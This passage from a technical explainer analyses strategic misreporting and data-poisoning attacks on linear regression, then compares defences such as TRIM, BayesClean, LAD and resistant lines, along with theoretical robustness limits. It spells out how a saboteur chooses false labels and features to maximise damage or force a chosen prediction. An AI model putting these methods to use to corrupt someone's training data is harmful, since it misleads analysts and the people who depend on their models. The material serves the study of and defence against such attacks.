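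| Payments with privacy | The prior for the coefficients and noise, and how privacy costs are distributed | The same prior, and that most others are honest |
| Shared benefit, no payments | The precision of each report | The others' costs and at least the distribution of their features |

The incentives can fail if the analyst is wrong about a supplier's costs or beliefs. In the example with five people, suppose each measurement costs one supplier 2 euros instead of 1. That supplier would expect to lose about 3.3 euros even at their best level of effort, so they would refuse. If each measurement costs them only 50 cents, they make more measurements than the analyst wanted and keep about 2.3 euros of profit. Being wrong about a supplier's prior brings back false reports. Suppose the supplier with a label of 21 expected an average of 11 beforehand, while the analyst still assumes they expected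 15. The supplier now expects the others' average to be 16, and must report 17 for the analyst to calculate 16.

The games without payments require the analyst to know less, but they assume that suppliers state their precision truthfully. Gast and colleagues consider this reasonable when, for example, a hospital holds the data and adds the noise that each patient has chosen. Otherwise, a supplier could exaggerate their precision to gain weight in the fit. An analyst who can't verify the precisions can use OLS, which ignores them, and Roussillon and colleagues prove that the same rates apply. But OLS gives a very noisy report as much weight as a precise one, so a single supplier with a very high cost of precision can make the estimate arbitrarily bad.

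In theory, the analyst could also stop free-riding with payments that change each supplier's cost function. Roussillon and colleagues reject this as impractical because the analyst would need detailed knowledge of the true costs and might need an arbitrarily large budget.

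## How does a saboteur poison a regression, and how well do practical defences work?

In what computer scientists call poisoning, a saboteur picks false data to make the fitted model as wrong as possible, either in general or about one particular case. The usual practical defence is to drop the points that fit worst and refit the model. This undid nearly all the damage in early tests, but the analyst in those tests knew how many points were false. Without that knowledge the defence can fail badly. It also discards unusual data from honest suppliers.

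### An optimisation inside an optimisation

Suppose $D$ is the honest data and the saboteur adds the points $P$. The analyst fits the model to both together:

$$\hat\beta(P) = \arg\min_\beta \sum_{i \in D \cup P} (\tilde y_i - x_i^\top\beta)^2 .$$

The saboteur chooses $P$ to make this model as inaccurate as possible on a set $V$ of correctly labelled points:

$$\max_P \sum_{j \in V} \left(y_j - x_j^\top\hat\beta(P)\right)^2 .$$

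The saboteur uses a representative sample as $V$ to cause errors in general, or a single case to make the prediction for that case wrong. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of this two-level problem for linear regression.

If the saboteur can falsify only labels, the worst lie under OLS is at a limit of the permitted range, because a lie of $t$ adds $H_{ii}t^2$ to the total squared error, by the earlier formula. In the eight-person tax example, the person at income 2 has a true label of 4.4. Someone who wanted an accurate prediction there would report about 3.1, which adds less than 1 to the total squared error. A saboteur would report 24, which raises the total from 91 to 251 and makes the line slope downwards.

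With several saboteurs, the increase is $t^\top H t$, where $t$ lists their lies. This function is convex, so it is largest at a corner of the permitted range, where every saboteur reports the highest or lowest value allowed, but with $k$ saboteurs there are $2^k$ corners to compare. Limiting the total size of the lies helps the analyst more than limiting the range of each report, because the squared error can't rise by more than the sum of the squared lies. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) solves a version with a similar budget, in which the attacker alters the labels of real points, and reports that the damage carries over to new data.

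Forcing one chosen prediction is easier to analyse, because an OLS prediction is a weighted sum of the reports. The analyst can rank suppliers by their weight times how far each can misreport, then count how many would have to lie to force the prediction. In the tax example, the people at incomes 12 and 14 could raise the prediction at income 16 from 14.3 to 20.3 by both reporting 24. The same count is much harder for linear classifiers, which sort cases into two classes. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, prove that the problem is NP-complete. Their software found a handwritten 0 that a classifier could be made to read as a 4 by changing two labels out of thousands.

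### How close do known attacks come to the worst case?

A saboteur who can also choose the features of added points can give those points high leverage, and the simple formulas no longer apply. In this setting, most attack methods start from some false points and adjust them until no small change increases the error further. This finds a damaging attack, but not necessarily the worst one.

Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) report in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* that Guedes-Ayala and colleagues, who studied ridge regression in 2025, could find the provably worst attack only for toy examples. For logistic regression, which predicts probabilities, Costa and colleagues computed a much tighter upper bound on the damage, but still found it hard to prove that any attack was the worst possible.

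More is known about the regression lines that some databases use to guess where a record is stored. The feature is the record's key and the label is its rank, so a false key also shifts the rank of every later one. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) proves that the most damaging single key always lies next to an existing one. But repeatedly adding the most damaging key doesn't always produce the most damaging set. In an example with seven keys, adding two this way raises the mean squared error from 0.13 to 0.56, while the most damaging pair raises it to 0.60. The paper also calculates an upper limit on the damage any attack can do. In 3,000 test cases, this limit was on average only 3% above the damage from the one-at-a-time attack, and never more than 25% above it.

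Outside such special cases, the damage measured in an experiment is only a lower bound on what an attacker could do, and a defence that withstands the tested attacks may still fail against a better one.

### Doses, loans and houses

Jagielski and colleagues tested their attacks on three datasets.

| Data | Label | Features after coding |
|---|---|---|
| 5,700 patients | Dose of warfarin, a blood thinner | 167 |
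| 887,383 loans | Interest rate | 89 |
| 1,460 houses | Sale price | 275 |

The experiments used 1,400 records from each dataset, a third of them for training. False points were then added, making up between 4% and 20% of the training data. Their features and labels had to stay within the range of the real data. In the worst case, the mean squared error rose by a factor of 155.7, which makes the typical error about 12 times as large. The error rose less on the loan data, perhaps because a linear model already fitted them poorly.

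In the warfarin results, with 20% false points and a lasso penalty, the predicted dose changed by at least 93% for three-quarters of patients and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. (The paper's text calls these figures averages, but its table gives them as quantiles.) With 8% false points, the predicted dose still changed by at least 75% for half the patients.

These models were unusually easy to shift with poisoned data, because each had only about 467 honest training points and the housing model had 276 coefficients. Without a penalty, and if no feature were redundant, its average leverage would be almost 0.6. A model trained on more data with fewer features would probably be harder to shift.

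A single contributor can still do real harm in a larger dataset. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, point out that 59 contributors assembled the warfarin data, so each supplied 1.7% on average. When they added 2% false points, the median error across seven regression methods rose from 8.49 to 11.07. The number of patients with an acceptable dose, within 20% of the correct one, fell by about a fifth. Across 26 datasets, 4% false points doubled the mean squared error of most methods.

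In the warfarin test, Huber regression's error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. Yet when Jagielski and colleagues tried it on the housing data, the error was 3.28 times as large as with no defence. The likely reason is leverage. Müller and colleagues used false labels with ordinary features, and a rule like Huber's or LAD limits how much a false label can affect the fit, but it gives no such protection against an attacker who also chooses the features.

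### What each extra percent of false data buys

Granziol and Flynn explain why a small share can matter so much. Their attacker, as before, adds a pattern to some points and changes their labels from $-1$ to $+1$. In their model the ordinary features say nothing about the label, so an honest fit would predict 0 on average. Let $\theta$ be the poisoned share and $a$ the size of the pattern, measured against the ordinary spread of a feature. Using random matrix theory, which describes large tables of random numbers, they derive the average output for a new case that carries the pattern. Without a penalty, it should be

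$$\frac{a^2\theta}{1 + a^2\theta} .$$

(They print twice this value, because the calculation overlooks the labels of $-1$ that the poisoned points had before. The printed version could exceed 1, the highest label in the data.)

The formula is a weighted average of $+1$, the value that fits the poisoned points, and 0, the value that fits the honest ones. The weights, $a^2\theta$ and 1, measure how much each group varies in the direction of the pattern. With $a = 5$, poisoning 1% of the data gives an output of 0.2, 4% gives 0.5 and 16% gives 0.8. The effect is roughly proportional to the poisoned share at first and then levels off, so the first few percent do the most harm. Granziol and Flynn saw the same shape in experiments with image classifiers.

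### TRIM

Jagielski and colleagues proposed a defence called TRIM, which looks for a subset of the data that a linear model fits well. Suppose the analyst has $N$ points and believes that $n$ of them are unpoisoned.

1. Pick $n$ points at random and fit the model to them.
2. Calculate the residuals of all $N$ points under this model.
3. Keep the $n$ points with the smallest residuals and fit the model again.
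4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error on the kept points stops falling.

Step 3 cannot increase the error on the kept points, because it first swaps in points that fit at least as well and then refits the model to them. There are finitely many subsets, so the procedure must stop, and in the experiments it stopped within a few dozen rounds.

But TRIM may stop too early. Suppose an analyst applies it to the eight people in the tax example, all of them honest, and assumes that two are lying. If the first random draw leaves out the people with incomes 10 and 16, these two also have the largest residuals under the resulting line, so TRIM stops at once. The same happens if the draw leaves out the people with incomes 10 and 12.

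| People dropped | Slope | Squared error, six kept | Squared error, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (OLS) | 0.66 | – | 91.1 |
| 10 and 16 | 0.89 | 45.0 | 100.3 |
| 10 and 12 | 0.52 | 34.5 | 115.0 |

The slope depends on which subset TRIM randomly starts from. Dropping 10 and 12 gives the smallest error possible with six people, but a run that starts from the other subset never reaches it. With honest data, the lower-error subset gives the worse model.

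In the 2018 experiments, TRIM's mean squared error with ridge and lasso penalties was always within 1% of the unpoisoned model's. Huber regression's error was up to 1,295 times TRIM's. TRIM took 0.02 seconds on the housing data. Jagielski and colleagues also prove an error bound, but it applies to the best subset rather than the one TRIM finds.

The test favoured TRIM in two ways. First, the attacks were designed to damage an undefended model, not to add points that TRIM would keep. Second, as Müller and colleagues object, TRIM was given the true number of false points, which a real analyst wouldn't know.

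### What filtering costs honest suppliers

Müller and colleagues tested how TRIM performs when the analyst has to guess the share of false points. They poisoned three datasets with 4% false points and ran TRIM with assumed shares from 0% to 10%. The error on new data was lowest when the assumed share was 4%. Lower guesses left false points in the data, while higher guesses made TRIM remove honest points and lose the information in them.

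A version called iTrim repeats TRIM with larger and larger assumed shares of false points, and stops when dropping more points hardly reduces the error on those that remain. On the warfarin data with 2% false points, iTrim brought the median error back to 8.51, close to the 8.49 on clean data. It relies on a sharp change in the error once the false points are gone, which is easy to see when those points fit very badly but harder to see when the honest data are noisy.

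Wen and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, instead assume from the outset that 20% of the data are false. Their defence, Proda, draws many small random groups of points and fits a model to each, hoping that at least one group contains no false points. It then refits each model to the points closest to it and keeps the one with the smallest error. With groups of five, 29 draws reduce the chance that every group contains a false point to 1 in 100,000. But a group needs at least as many points as the model has coefficients. The loan model has 90, so reaching the same odds would take about six billion draws. Wen and colleagues tested the defence with only three to eight features.

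A filter may remove the people whose data the model most needs. In the tax example, the people at incomes 10 and 12 have unusually high labels, 15 and 15.8. If a filter removes them, the model's predictions for them fall from 10.3 and 11.6 to 8.5 and 9.6. In the warfarin data, the equivalent would be a patient who needs a very unusual dose.

Filtering also gives honest people a reason to lie. Suppose the analyst always finds the six of the eight points that best fit a line. If the person at income 12 reports 14 instead of their true 15.8, the filter keeps them and drops the honest person at income 6. The liar's prediction rises from 9.6 to 10.0, which is closer to their true value. So an analyst who replaces LAD with a filter to protect against saboteurs loses LAD's guarantee that other people can't gain by lying.

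### BayesClean

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) shows that earlier defences largely fail against less conspicuous poisoning. It proposes a defence called BayesClean, which can be used without knowing how many points are false.

It uses Bayesian linear regression, which treats the coefficients as uncertain and gives each point a predicted label together with a standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

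$$\sigma_i^2 = s^2 + x_i^\top \Sigma\, x_i .$$

Here $s^2$ is the estimated variance of the labels around the model, and $\Sigma$ describes the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. If the data outweigh the analyst's prior beliefs, $\sigma_i^2$ is approximately $s^2(1 + H_{ii})$, which again depends on the point's leverage $H_{ii}$. BayesClean accepts points whose labels are within $c_1\sigma_i$ of the prediction, rejects those more than $c_2\sigma_i$ away, and flags those in between for inspection.

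The method estimates $s^2$ from all the data, including the false points. When the false points contradict the honest ones, no line fits both groups well, so $s^2$ rises and the band widens. Many false points can pull the line so far that honest points have the larger residuals. TRIM must drop a fixed number of points, so it then drops honest ones. A wider band can keep those honest points, although it may also keep some false ones.

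Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the defences with up to 45% false points and averaged over ten random splits of each dataset.

| Data | Training points | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3,361 | 88 |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 |
| Boston housing | 253 | 13 |
| Appliance energy use | 9,868 | 16 |

TRIM, Proda and SEVER (which looks for points with an unusually large influence on the coefficients) mostly did well when few points were false and worse as the share of false points grew. In some cases the model was less accurate than with no defence. BayesClean was competitive at low shares and better than most of the others above roughly 20% to 30%. In an artificial example where TRIM was given the exact number of false points, it began to miss some at about 24%, while BayesClean still worked at 30%.

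The comparison is somewhat harsh on the older methods. The experimenters couldn't assume that the share of false points was known, so they set these defences to reject 40% of the data every time, even when the actual share was far lower. They also gave Proda groups of five points, far too few to determine a loan model with 89 coefficients.

BayesClean can discard most of a dataset even when nobody has poisoned it. In the experiments, $c_1$ was 0.5 and the method removed flagged points as well as rejected ones. If honest errors are normally distributed, only about 38% of honest points lie within half a standard deviation of the prediction and would be kept. (The paper's printed formula compares the edge of the band with the size of the label instead of its distance from the prediction, so the actual share may differ.) This loss may be tolerable in a dataset with 9,868 points, but probably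 isn't in one with 253 points and 14 coefficients to estimate.

DUTI, an older defence in the same comparison, uses a small set of verified points to identify the training points that do the most damage. It also did well, except on the Boston housing data, where it had only eight verified points, fewer than the model has coefficients.

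## What accuracy can be guaranteed when a share of the data is corrupted?

If an opponent controls a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, no rule can guarantee an error much below $\varepsilon$ times the standard deviation of the noise in the honest data, however much data the analyst collects. Fast algorithms come close to this limit if the honest features are well behaved. LAD also comes close when only labels are false, but a single point with a false feature can make its error arbitrarily large.

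### What the opponent may change

Suppose the honest labels follow a true linear model plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. An opponent who knows the learning rule looks at all $n$ data points and changes up to $\varepsilon n$ of them. In the milder version, the opponent can change only labels, while in the harsher version the opponent can replace whole points, including their features. Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026) call the harsher version strong contamination in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*.

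Some error is unavoidable. Suppose the analyst is estimating a single number from data with normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the truth is either 0 or $\delta$. The two bell curves differ in about $0.4\,\delta/\sigma$ of their area. If that share is at most $2\varepsilon$, the opponent can change a share $\varepsilon$ of either dataset so that both look the same. The analyst then has to give the same answer in both cases, and will be wrong by at least $\delta/2$ in one of them. For the largest such $\delta$, this error is about $2.5\,\varepsilon\sigma$, or a tenth of $\sigma$ when 4% of the data is false. More data doesn't remove this error, because the number of false points grows in proportion.

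For estimating a single number, the median is strategyproof and also protects against sabotage as well as any rule can. An opponent who moves a small share $\varepsilon$ of the reports from below the median to above it shifts the median by about $2.5\,\varepsilon\sigma$.

### Breakdown points

An older and cruder measure is the breakdown point, the smallest share of false data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. Rousseeuw (1984) notes in *Least Median of Squares Regression* that it can't exceed 50%, since beyond that nobody could tell which part of the data is good. For OLS with $n$ data points it is $1/n$, because the line moves in proportion to the size of a lie, so a single false point can move it arbitrarily far.

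For LAD with false labels only, the breakdown point depends on the features. Suppose the saboteurs try to drag the line away by adding a large multiple of some other line $g(x) = a + bx$ to it. Each honest report's error then grows in proportion to $|g(x_i)|$, while each false report's error can shrink by at most that much. LAD therefore stays put as long as the false points hold less than half of the total:

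$$\sum_{i \text{ false}} |g(x_i)| \;<\; \tfrac12 \sum_{\text{all } i} |g(x_i)| \qquad \text{for every line } g .$$

In the eight-person tax example, no one can hold more than 28% of the total, so one false label can't break LAD, however large it is. The people at incomes 14 and 16 together can hold exactly half, which is the borderline, and the top three can hold about two-thirds. If many people have evenly spread incomes, the threshold is 25%.

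Flores's *Robustness of ℓ1-Norm Estimation* shows that LAD can tolerate a larger share of false labels when there are more features, contrary to a common belief that adding features weakens it. If the feature vectors all have the same length and are spread evenly over all directions, LAD very probably withstands about 30% false labels with a moderate number of features, and this share approaches 50% as the number of features grows.

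A finite error can still be large, though. With one false label among the eight people, Flores's bound allows the distances between the fitted and true lines, summed over the eight incomes, to reach 4.5 times the honest people's total noise.

### One false feature

Now suppose the person at income 16 claims an income of 40 and reports a label of 0.

| Rule | Slope, honest data | Slope with the false point |
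|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.66 | −0.16 |
| LAD | 0.64 | −0.32 |
| LAD with leverage weights | 0.64 | −0.20 |
| Resistant line | 0.64 | 0.64 |

LAD does worse than OLS. By the earlier condition for a LAD fit, the other points must balance any point that isn't on the line. Their distances from income 8 add up to 24, so they can't balance a point with an income more than 24 above 8. So anyone who claims an income over 32 forces the line through their own point and can choose any label. LAD therefore has a breakdown point of $1/n$ when features can be false, the same as OLS.

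Leverage weights make this easier. A false income raises the saboteur's leverage, which increases the weight of their report, so a claim of about 21 is enough.

The resistant line resists the saboteur because it uses the median of each outer group, and two honest people outnumber the saboteur in the group on the right. Saboteurs need half of one outer group to break the line. With three equal groups, that is one sixth of all the data, whether or not they can falsify features, because a false feature can move a saboteur into an outer group but they still count as only one data point there. With two equal groups, the share is a quarter.

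Large residuals don't reveal the false point either. The OLS line passes within 3.9 of it, and five of the seven honest people have larger residuals. TRIM, the defence that repeatedly drops the worst-fitting points, would find it only if its first random draw left it out. The chance of that is one in eight, even if the analyst correctly sets the number of false points to one.

Rousseeuw made the same point with 30 good points around the line $y = x + 2$ and a cluster of 20 bad ones to the right. OLS gave a slope of −0.47, and three robust methods then in use gave nearly the same line. Rousseeuw's method, which minimises the median squared residual instead of the sum, gave a slope of 0.97. For a straight line, this amounts to finding the narrowest strip that covers half of the points. The method withstands almost 50% false data, but its error shrinks only as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the error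 takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four. The search also becomes slow with many features.

### Looking for suspicious variance

Modern algorithms look for points that pull on the fit, whether or not their residuals are large. A point's pull is its residual multiplied by its features. In the example, with incomes measured from their average of 12, the false point has a residual of −3.9 and a feature of 28, for a pull of −110. The largest pull among the honest people is 59.

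Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression*, build their method on the fact that a few points can't shift an average far without also inflating the variance. For 1% of the data to shift an average by 1, those points must lie about 100 away, which adds $0.01 \times 100^2 = 100$ to the variance. In outline, the algorithm works like this:

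1. Fit OLS to the data and calculate every point's pull, which is a list of numbers when there are several features.
2. Find the direction in which the pulls vary most.
3. If the variance there is no larger than honest data would produce, stop and return the fit.
4. Otherwise, remove the points that lie so far out in that direction that few of them can be honest, and start again.

OLS always makes the pulls average zero over the data it is given. Once no direction has suspicious variance, the false points can't be contributing much to that average, so the honest pulls must average nearly zero as well. This happens only when the coefficients are close to the true ones. (The full algorithm also sets aside points with large residuals for part of each round, which lets it work with less data.)

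The method needs a standard for the variance of honest data, so it has to assume something about the features, as every guarantee of this kind does. Suppose a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the honest suppliers have a feature of 0 and the rest have a feature of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Only the distant suppliers carry any information about the slope, and the opponent can replace all of them. The variance of the feature is about 1 however small $\varepsilon$ is, so limiting the variance doesn't prevent this. Bakshi and Prasad (2020), in *Robust Linear Regression*, prove that such a limit isn't enough even if all the honest points lie exactly on a line.

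The usual remedy is to assume that the features are hypercontractive, which means that for some even number $k \ge 4$ and some constant $C$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v^\top x)^k\big] \le C\,\big(\mathbb{E}\big[(v^\top x)^2\big]\big)^{k/2} \qquad \text{for every direction } v,$$

where the features have mean zero, and a similar condition holds for the lower even powers. This rules out the example, because there the average fourth power is about $1/\varepsilon$. Normal features satisfy the condition for every $k$.

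### What the algorithms guarantee

Klivans, Kothari and Meka (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for data with both false labels and false features. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They start from the same problem as TRIM, which is to find a line and a large subset of the data that the line fits well. They prove that if the features are hypercontractive, any line that fits a large enough subset well must also fit the honest population well.

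This supports TRIM's goal but not its search method, which can get stuck. Finding the best subset is NP-hard in general, so Klivans and colleagues search over a larger set of mathematical objects that behave like probability distributions over subsets, where the search is feasible. Their proof that a good fit on a subset is trustworthy uses only simple inequalities, which still hold for the larger set.

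Bakshi and Prasad improved the accuracy by also using the assumption that the noise is unrelated to the features. The table gives the error, measured as the typical distance between the fitted and true predictions for a new honest case. It ignores constant factors, so it doesn't matter whether $d$ includes the intercept, and it leaves out logarithms in the amount of data.

| Result | Honest features | Data needed | Error |
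|---|---|---|---|
| Klivans and colleagues | Hypercontractive, $k=4$ | Polynomial in $d$ | $\varepsilon^{1/4}\sigma$ |
| Bakshi and Prasad | Hypercontractive, noise independent | $(d\log d)^{O(k)}$ | $\varepsilon^{1-1/k}\sigma$ |
| Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart | Normal, covariances known | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)\,\sigma$ |
| Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart | Normal, covariances unknown | $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)\,\sigma$ |
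| Adil and colleagues | Normal, covariances unknown, $\varepsilon\kappa$ small | $d/\varepsilon^4$ | $\sqrt{\varepsilon\kappa}\,\sigma$ |
| Lower limit for any rule | Normal | Unlimited | $\varepsilon\sigma$ |

(The figure for Klivans and colleagues assumes noise without very heavy tails. Their summary also omits a square root from the term for the noise, without which the bound would change with the units of the labels.)

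With $k=4$, cutting the share of false data by a factor of 16 divides the first bound by 2 and the second by 8. Bakshi and Prasad prove that $\varepsilon^{1-1/k}$ is the best possible rate under their assumptions. If the noise may depend on the features, the best rate is $\varepsilon^{1-2/k}$, which they also achieve.

### The price of a fast algorithm

When the features are normally distributed with unknown covariance, an exhaustive search can reach the limit of $\varepsilon\sigma$ with about $d/\varepsilon^2$ data points. The fast algorithm of Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart needs $d$ times as many points to get nearly as close. It uses the extra points, which don't need labels, to estimate the covariance, which it needs in order to identify variance that may come from corrupted data.

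They also give evidence that this gap is real, at least for statistical query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the data instead of individual points. Filtering and most other known methods can run this way. With far fewer than $d^2$ points, no fast algorithm of this type can guarantee an error much below $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sigma$. When 1% of the data is false, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is ten times $\varepsilon$. The result doesn't rule out a fast algorithm of some other type.

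Adil and colleagues show that an existing algorithm needs a number of points proportional to only $d$, instead of $d^2$, to reach an error of $\sqrt{\varepsilon\kappa}\,\sigma$. Here $\kappa$ is the condition number, the variance of the features in their most variable direction divided by the variance in their least variable one. It is large when some features are nearly redundant, such as the floor area and the number of rooms of a house. They also extend the evidence about statistical queries, which now suggests that no fast algorithm can reach a much smaller error with so few points.

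The saving is theoretical for many datasets. Ignoring constants and logarithms, $d/\varepsilon^4$ is smaller than $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ only if $d$ exceeds $1/\varepsilon^2$, which is 400 coefficients for 5% false data. And if $\varepsilon\kappa$ is large, the guarantee disappears. Adil and colleagues know of no fast algorithm that then provably beats always predicting 0 without at least about $\varepsilon^2d^2$ points. Their evidence for this case, which concerns tests based on low-degree polynomials, suggests that a fast algorithm needs at least about

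$$\min\left(d\,\varepsilon^2\kappa^2,\ \varepsilon^2 d^2\right)$$

points to do much better than that.

A similar gap appears when only a few of many coefficients are nonzero. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) compares two estimators for nearly redundant features. Corruption adds a squared error of order $\varepsilon$ to the estimator that uses exhaustive search, and of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ to the one that uses a fast method.

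For a straight line, none of this matters much, since a computer can simply try all the candidate lines.

### If the features can be trusted

LAD is a good choice when the analyst can verify the features. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, prove that with independent normal features of equal variance, and a small enough share of false labels, its error is at most of order

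$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{d/n} + \varepsilon\right).$$

In their model, each label is false with probability $\varepsilon$, at random, and the opponent chooses the values of the false labels. The error can then fall below $\varepsilon\sigma$. With a single feature and a line through the origin, the analyst can apply LAD only to the points with the largest feature values, where a false label of a given size tilts the line less. As the data accumulate, the analyst can use more and more extreme points, and the error tends to zero even if 10% of the labels are always false. The improvement is very slow, because the second term shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{\log n}$.

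With many features, the equivalent method requires an exhaustive search, and Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues give evidence that no fast algorithm can achieve an error below order $\varepsilon\sigma$. If the opponent can also choose which labels to falsify, even an exhaustive search can't achieve a lower error. So against false labels, LAD is about as accurate as any known fast method, and it gives suppliers no reason to lie.

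In forecasts based on past values, a single false entry can corrupt two data points. If last week's sales are the feature and this week's are the label, each weekly figure is the label in one data point and the feature in the next. *RobustLDS* (Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi, 2026) studies such time series.

### Why robust rules invite lying

Suppose five suppliers have true values of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. If they all report truthfully and the analyst drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest, the result is 2. One saboteur can't do much harm, because the analyst would drop an absurdly high or low report. But the supplier whose true value is 3 can raise the result to exactly 3 by reporting 6.

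As the tax example showed, people can also gain by lying when the rule filters out some points and fits OLS to the rest. Anyone whose point is kept still has leverage in that fit, so exaggerating a little helps them.

In a large dataset, a supplier may gain too little from lying to bother. When a straight line is fitted to data from 1,000 suppliers, the average leverage is 0.002. If the filter removes anyone more than three standard deviations from the line, a typical supplier can move their own prediction by only about $0.01\sigma$, unless the lie changes which other points the filter removes. The error bounds for a robust rule also hold whatever people's reasons for lying, so if 3% of suppliers are strategic, the analyst can treat them as 3% corruption.

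Accuracy guarantees for robust rules stop applying when most data suppliers are strategic, because no robust rule works when more than half of the data is false. A strategyproof rule still works in that case.

### Can one rule do both jobs?

The resistant line is group strategyproof and withstands false features from up to a sixth of the suppliers. With one normally distributed feature and normal noise, its error is also of order $\varepsilon\sigma$, because false points can push each group's median past only a small share of the honest residuals.

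The analyst can also repair LAD by reducing the weight of anyone whose feature is extreme, since LAD's weights may depend on the features. In the tax example, suppose everyone within 7 of the median income of 9 has a weight of 1, and anyone further away has a weight of 7 divided by their distance from the median. The weights don't change the fit to the honest data, since every honest income is within 7 of the median. Someone who claims an income of 40 gets a weight of 0.23, and the slope stays at 0.64. The rule is still group strategyproof in the labels, even if some of the features are false, because the proof for weighted LAD works with any features. As before, a supplier who can falsify their own feature may still gain by doing so.

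Both solutions get weaker as features are added. Rousseeuw reports that the methods then in use for reducing the weight of extreme features withstand corruption of at most $1/(d+1)$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of coefficients. With 20 coefficients, that is under 5%. For resistant hyperplanes with two features, the earlier argument guarantees groups of only about 1/24 of the suppliers, so corrupting 2% of the data could be enough to break the fit.

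For a straight line, the rules compare as follows. The figures for LAD assume an evenly spread feature.

| Rule | Can a false label pay? | False labels tolerated | False features tolerated | Accuracy on honest data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | Yes | None | None | Smallest squared error |
| LAD | No | 25% | None | At most $n$ times the minimum; needs 57% more data than OLS if the noise is normal |
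| LAD with leverage weights | No | About 20% | None | At most 3 times the minimum |
| Resistant line, three groups | No | 1/6 | 1/6 | No fixed factor; needs about twice as much data as OLS if noise and feature are normal |
| TRIM | Yes | The share it drops, if it finds the best subset | The same | Loses the honest points it drops |
| Filtering by variance | Yes | A small fixed share | The same, if honest features are well behaved | Close to OLS if it removes few points |

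No rule in the table both tolerates false features and keeps its squared error within a fixed factor of the minimum on every dataset, and no other rule can, strategyproof or not. Suppose a rule's squared error is never more than $R$ times the minimum. Let every honest supplier have a label of 0, and let one saboteur submit a point with feature $z$ and label $Bz$. The line $y = Bx$ passes through the saboteur's point and has a squared error of $B^2\sum_i x_i^2$ on the honest points, however large $z$ is. The rule's squared error is therefore at most $R\,B^2\sum_i x_i^2$. If $z$ is large enough, only lines with a slope close to $B$ have an error that small, so the saboteur can force the rule's slope close to any value by choosing $B$.

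The two goals require changing the weights in opposite directions. In the earlier example with 24 suppliers, leverage weights cut LAD's squared error from 200 to 22 because they gave more influence to two honest suppliers far from the rest. A rule that guards against false features would give those two less influence, and its error would stay at 200. The analyst can't tell from the reported numbers alone whether such suppliers are honest and has to find out some other way, such as by checking their features.
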